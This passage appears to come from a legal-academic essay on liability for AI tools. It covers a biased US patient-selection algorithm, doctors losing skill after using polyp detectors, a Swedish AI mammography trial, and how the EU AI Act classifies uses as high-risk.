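Sometimes it is unclear whether a tool has malfunctioned. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using health spending as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the algorithm passed over many of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm worked as a predictor of spending, but if its purpose was to find the sickest patients, it malfunctioned each time it passed over someone sicker than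 the people it chose.

The broad sense of "malfunction" therefore covers part of this third argument, but not the case of a polyp detector that works well and leaves doctors less attentive when they work without it. That case is still an objection to making malfunction a condition, as the failure route in the AI Act does, though the evidence that it happens in hospitals is limited. It is not an objection to the but-for or NESS tests, because an investigator can apply either one to the decision to introduce a tool. Tort law already does something similar when it allows claims about defective design, as in *Benavides*.

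### Net benefit, and rules that need no malfunction

A maker can reply that patients are better off with its tool than without it. The best evidence for this in medicine is a Swedish trial, also covered in the review, that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and spent 44% less effort reading. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, more cancers would have appeared between screening rounds, but these were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without).

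This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban the tool, but it doesn't help the maker of the invented advice tool, which does more harm than good.

The comparison also depends on whether the doctors working without AI have used it before. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool and 22.4% without it during the same months, so the tool seems to help. But the 25.3% looks like a decline from the 28.4% recorded before the tool arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had become worse at working without it. Zhou cites 44 trials with average detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, and replies that one would have to check whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI before. A fair test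 of net benefit needs some doctors who have never used the tool, and they are becoming harder to find.

Regulators can avoid much of this dispute by classifying systems by their use. Annex III of the AI Act makes a system that ranks job applicants high-risk even if it never malfunctions, unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). A polyp detector sold as a medical device in its own right can also be high-risk as a product, even if its failure wouldn't be dangerous. Its maker must then consider the foreseeable risks of using it as intended, which could include loss of skill among the doctors who use it.

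Such lists cover only the uses that legislators thought of. In education, for example, Annex III covers systems used to decide who gets a place, assess what students have learned or detect cheating in exams. A homework assistant that only supplies correct answers is probably not on the list, even if pupils who rely on it become worse at fractions.
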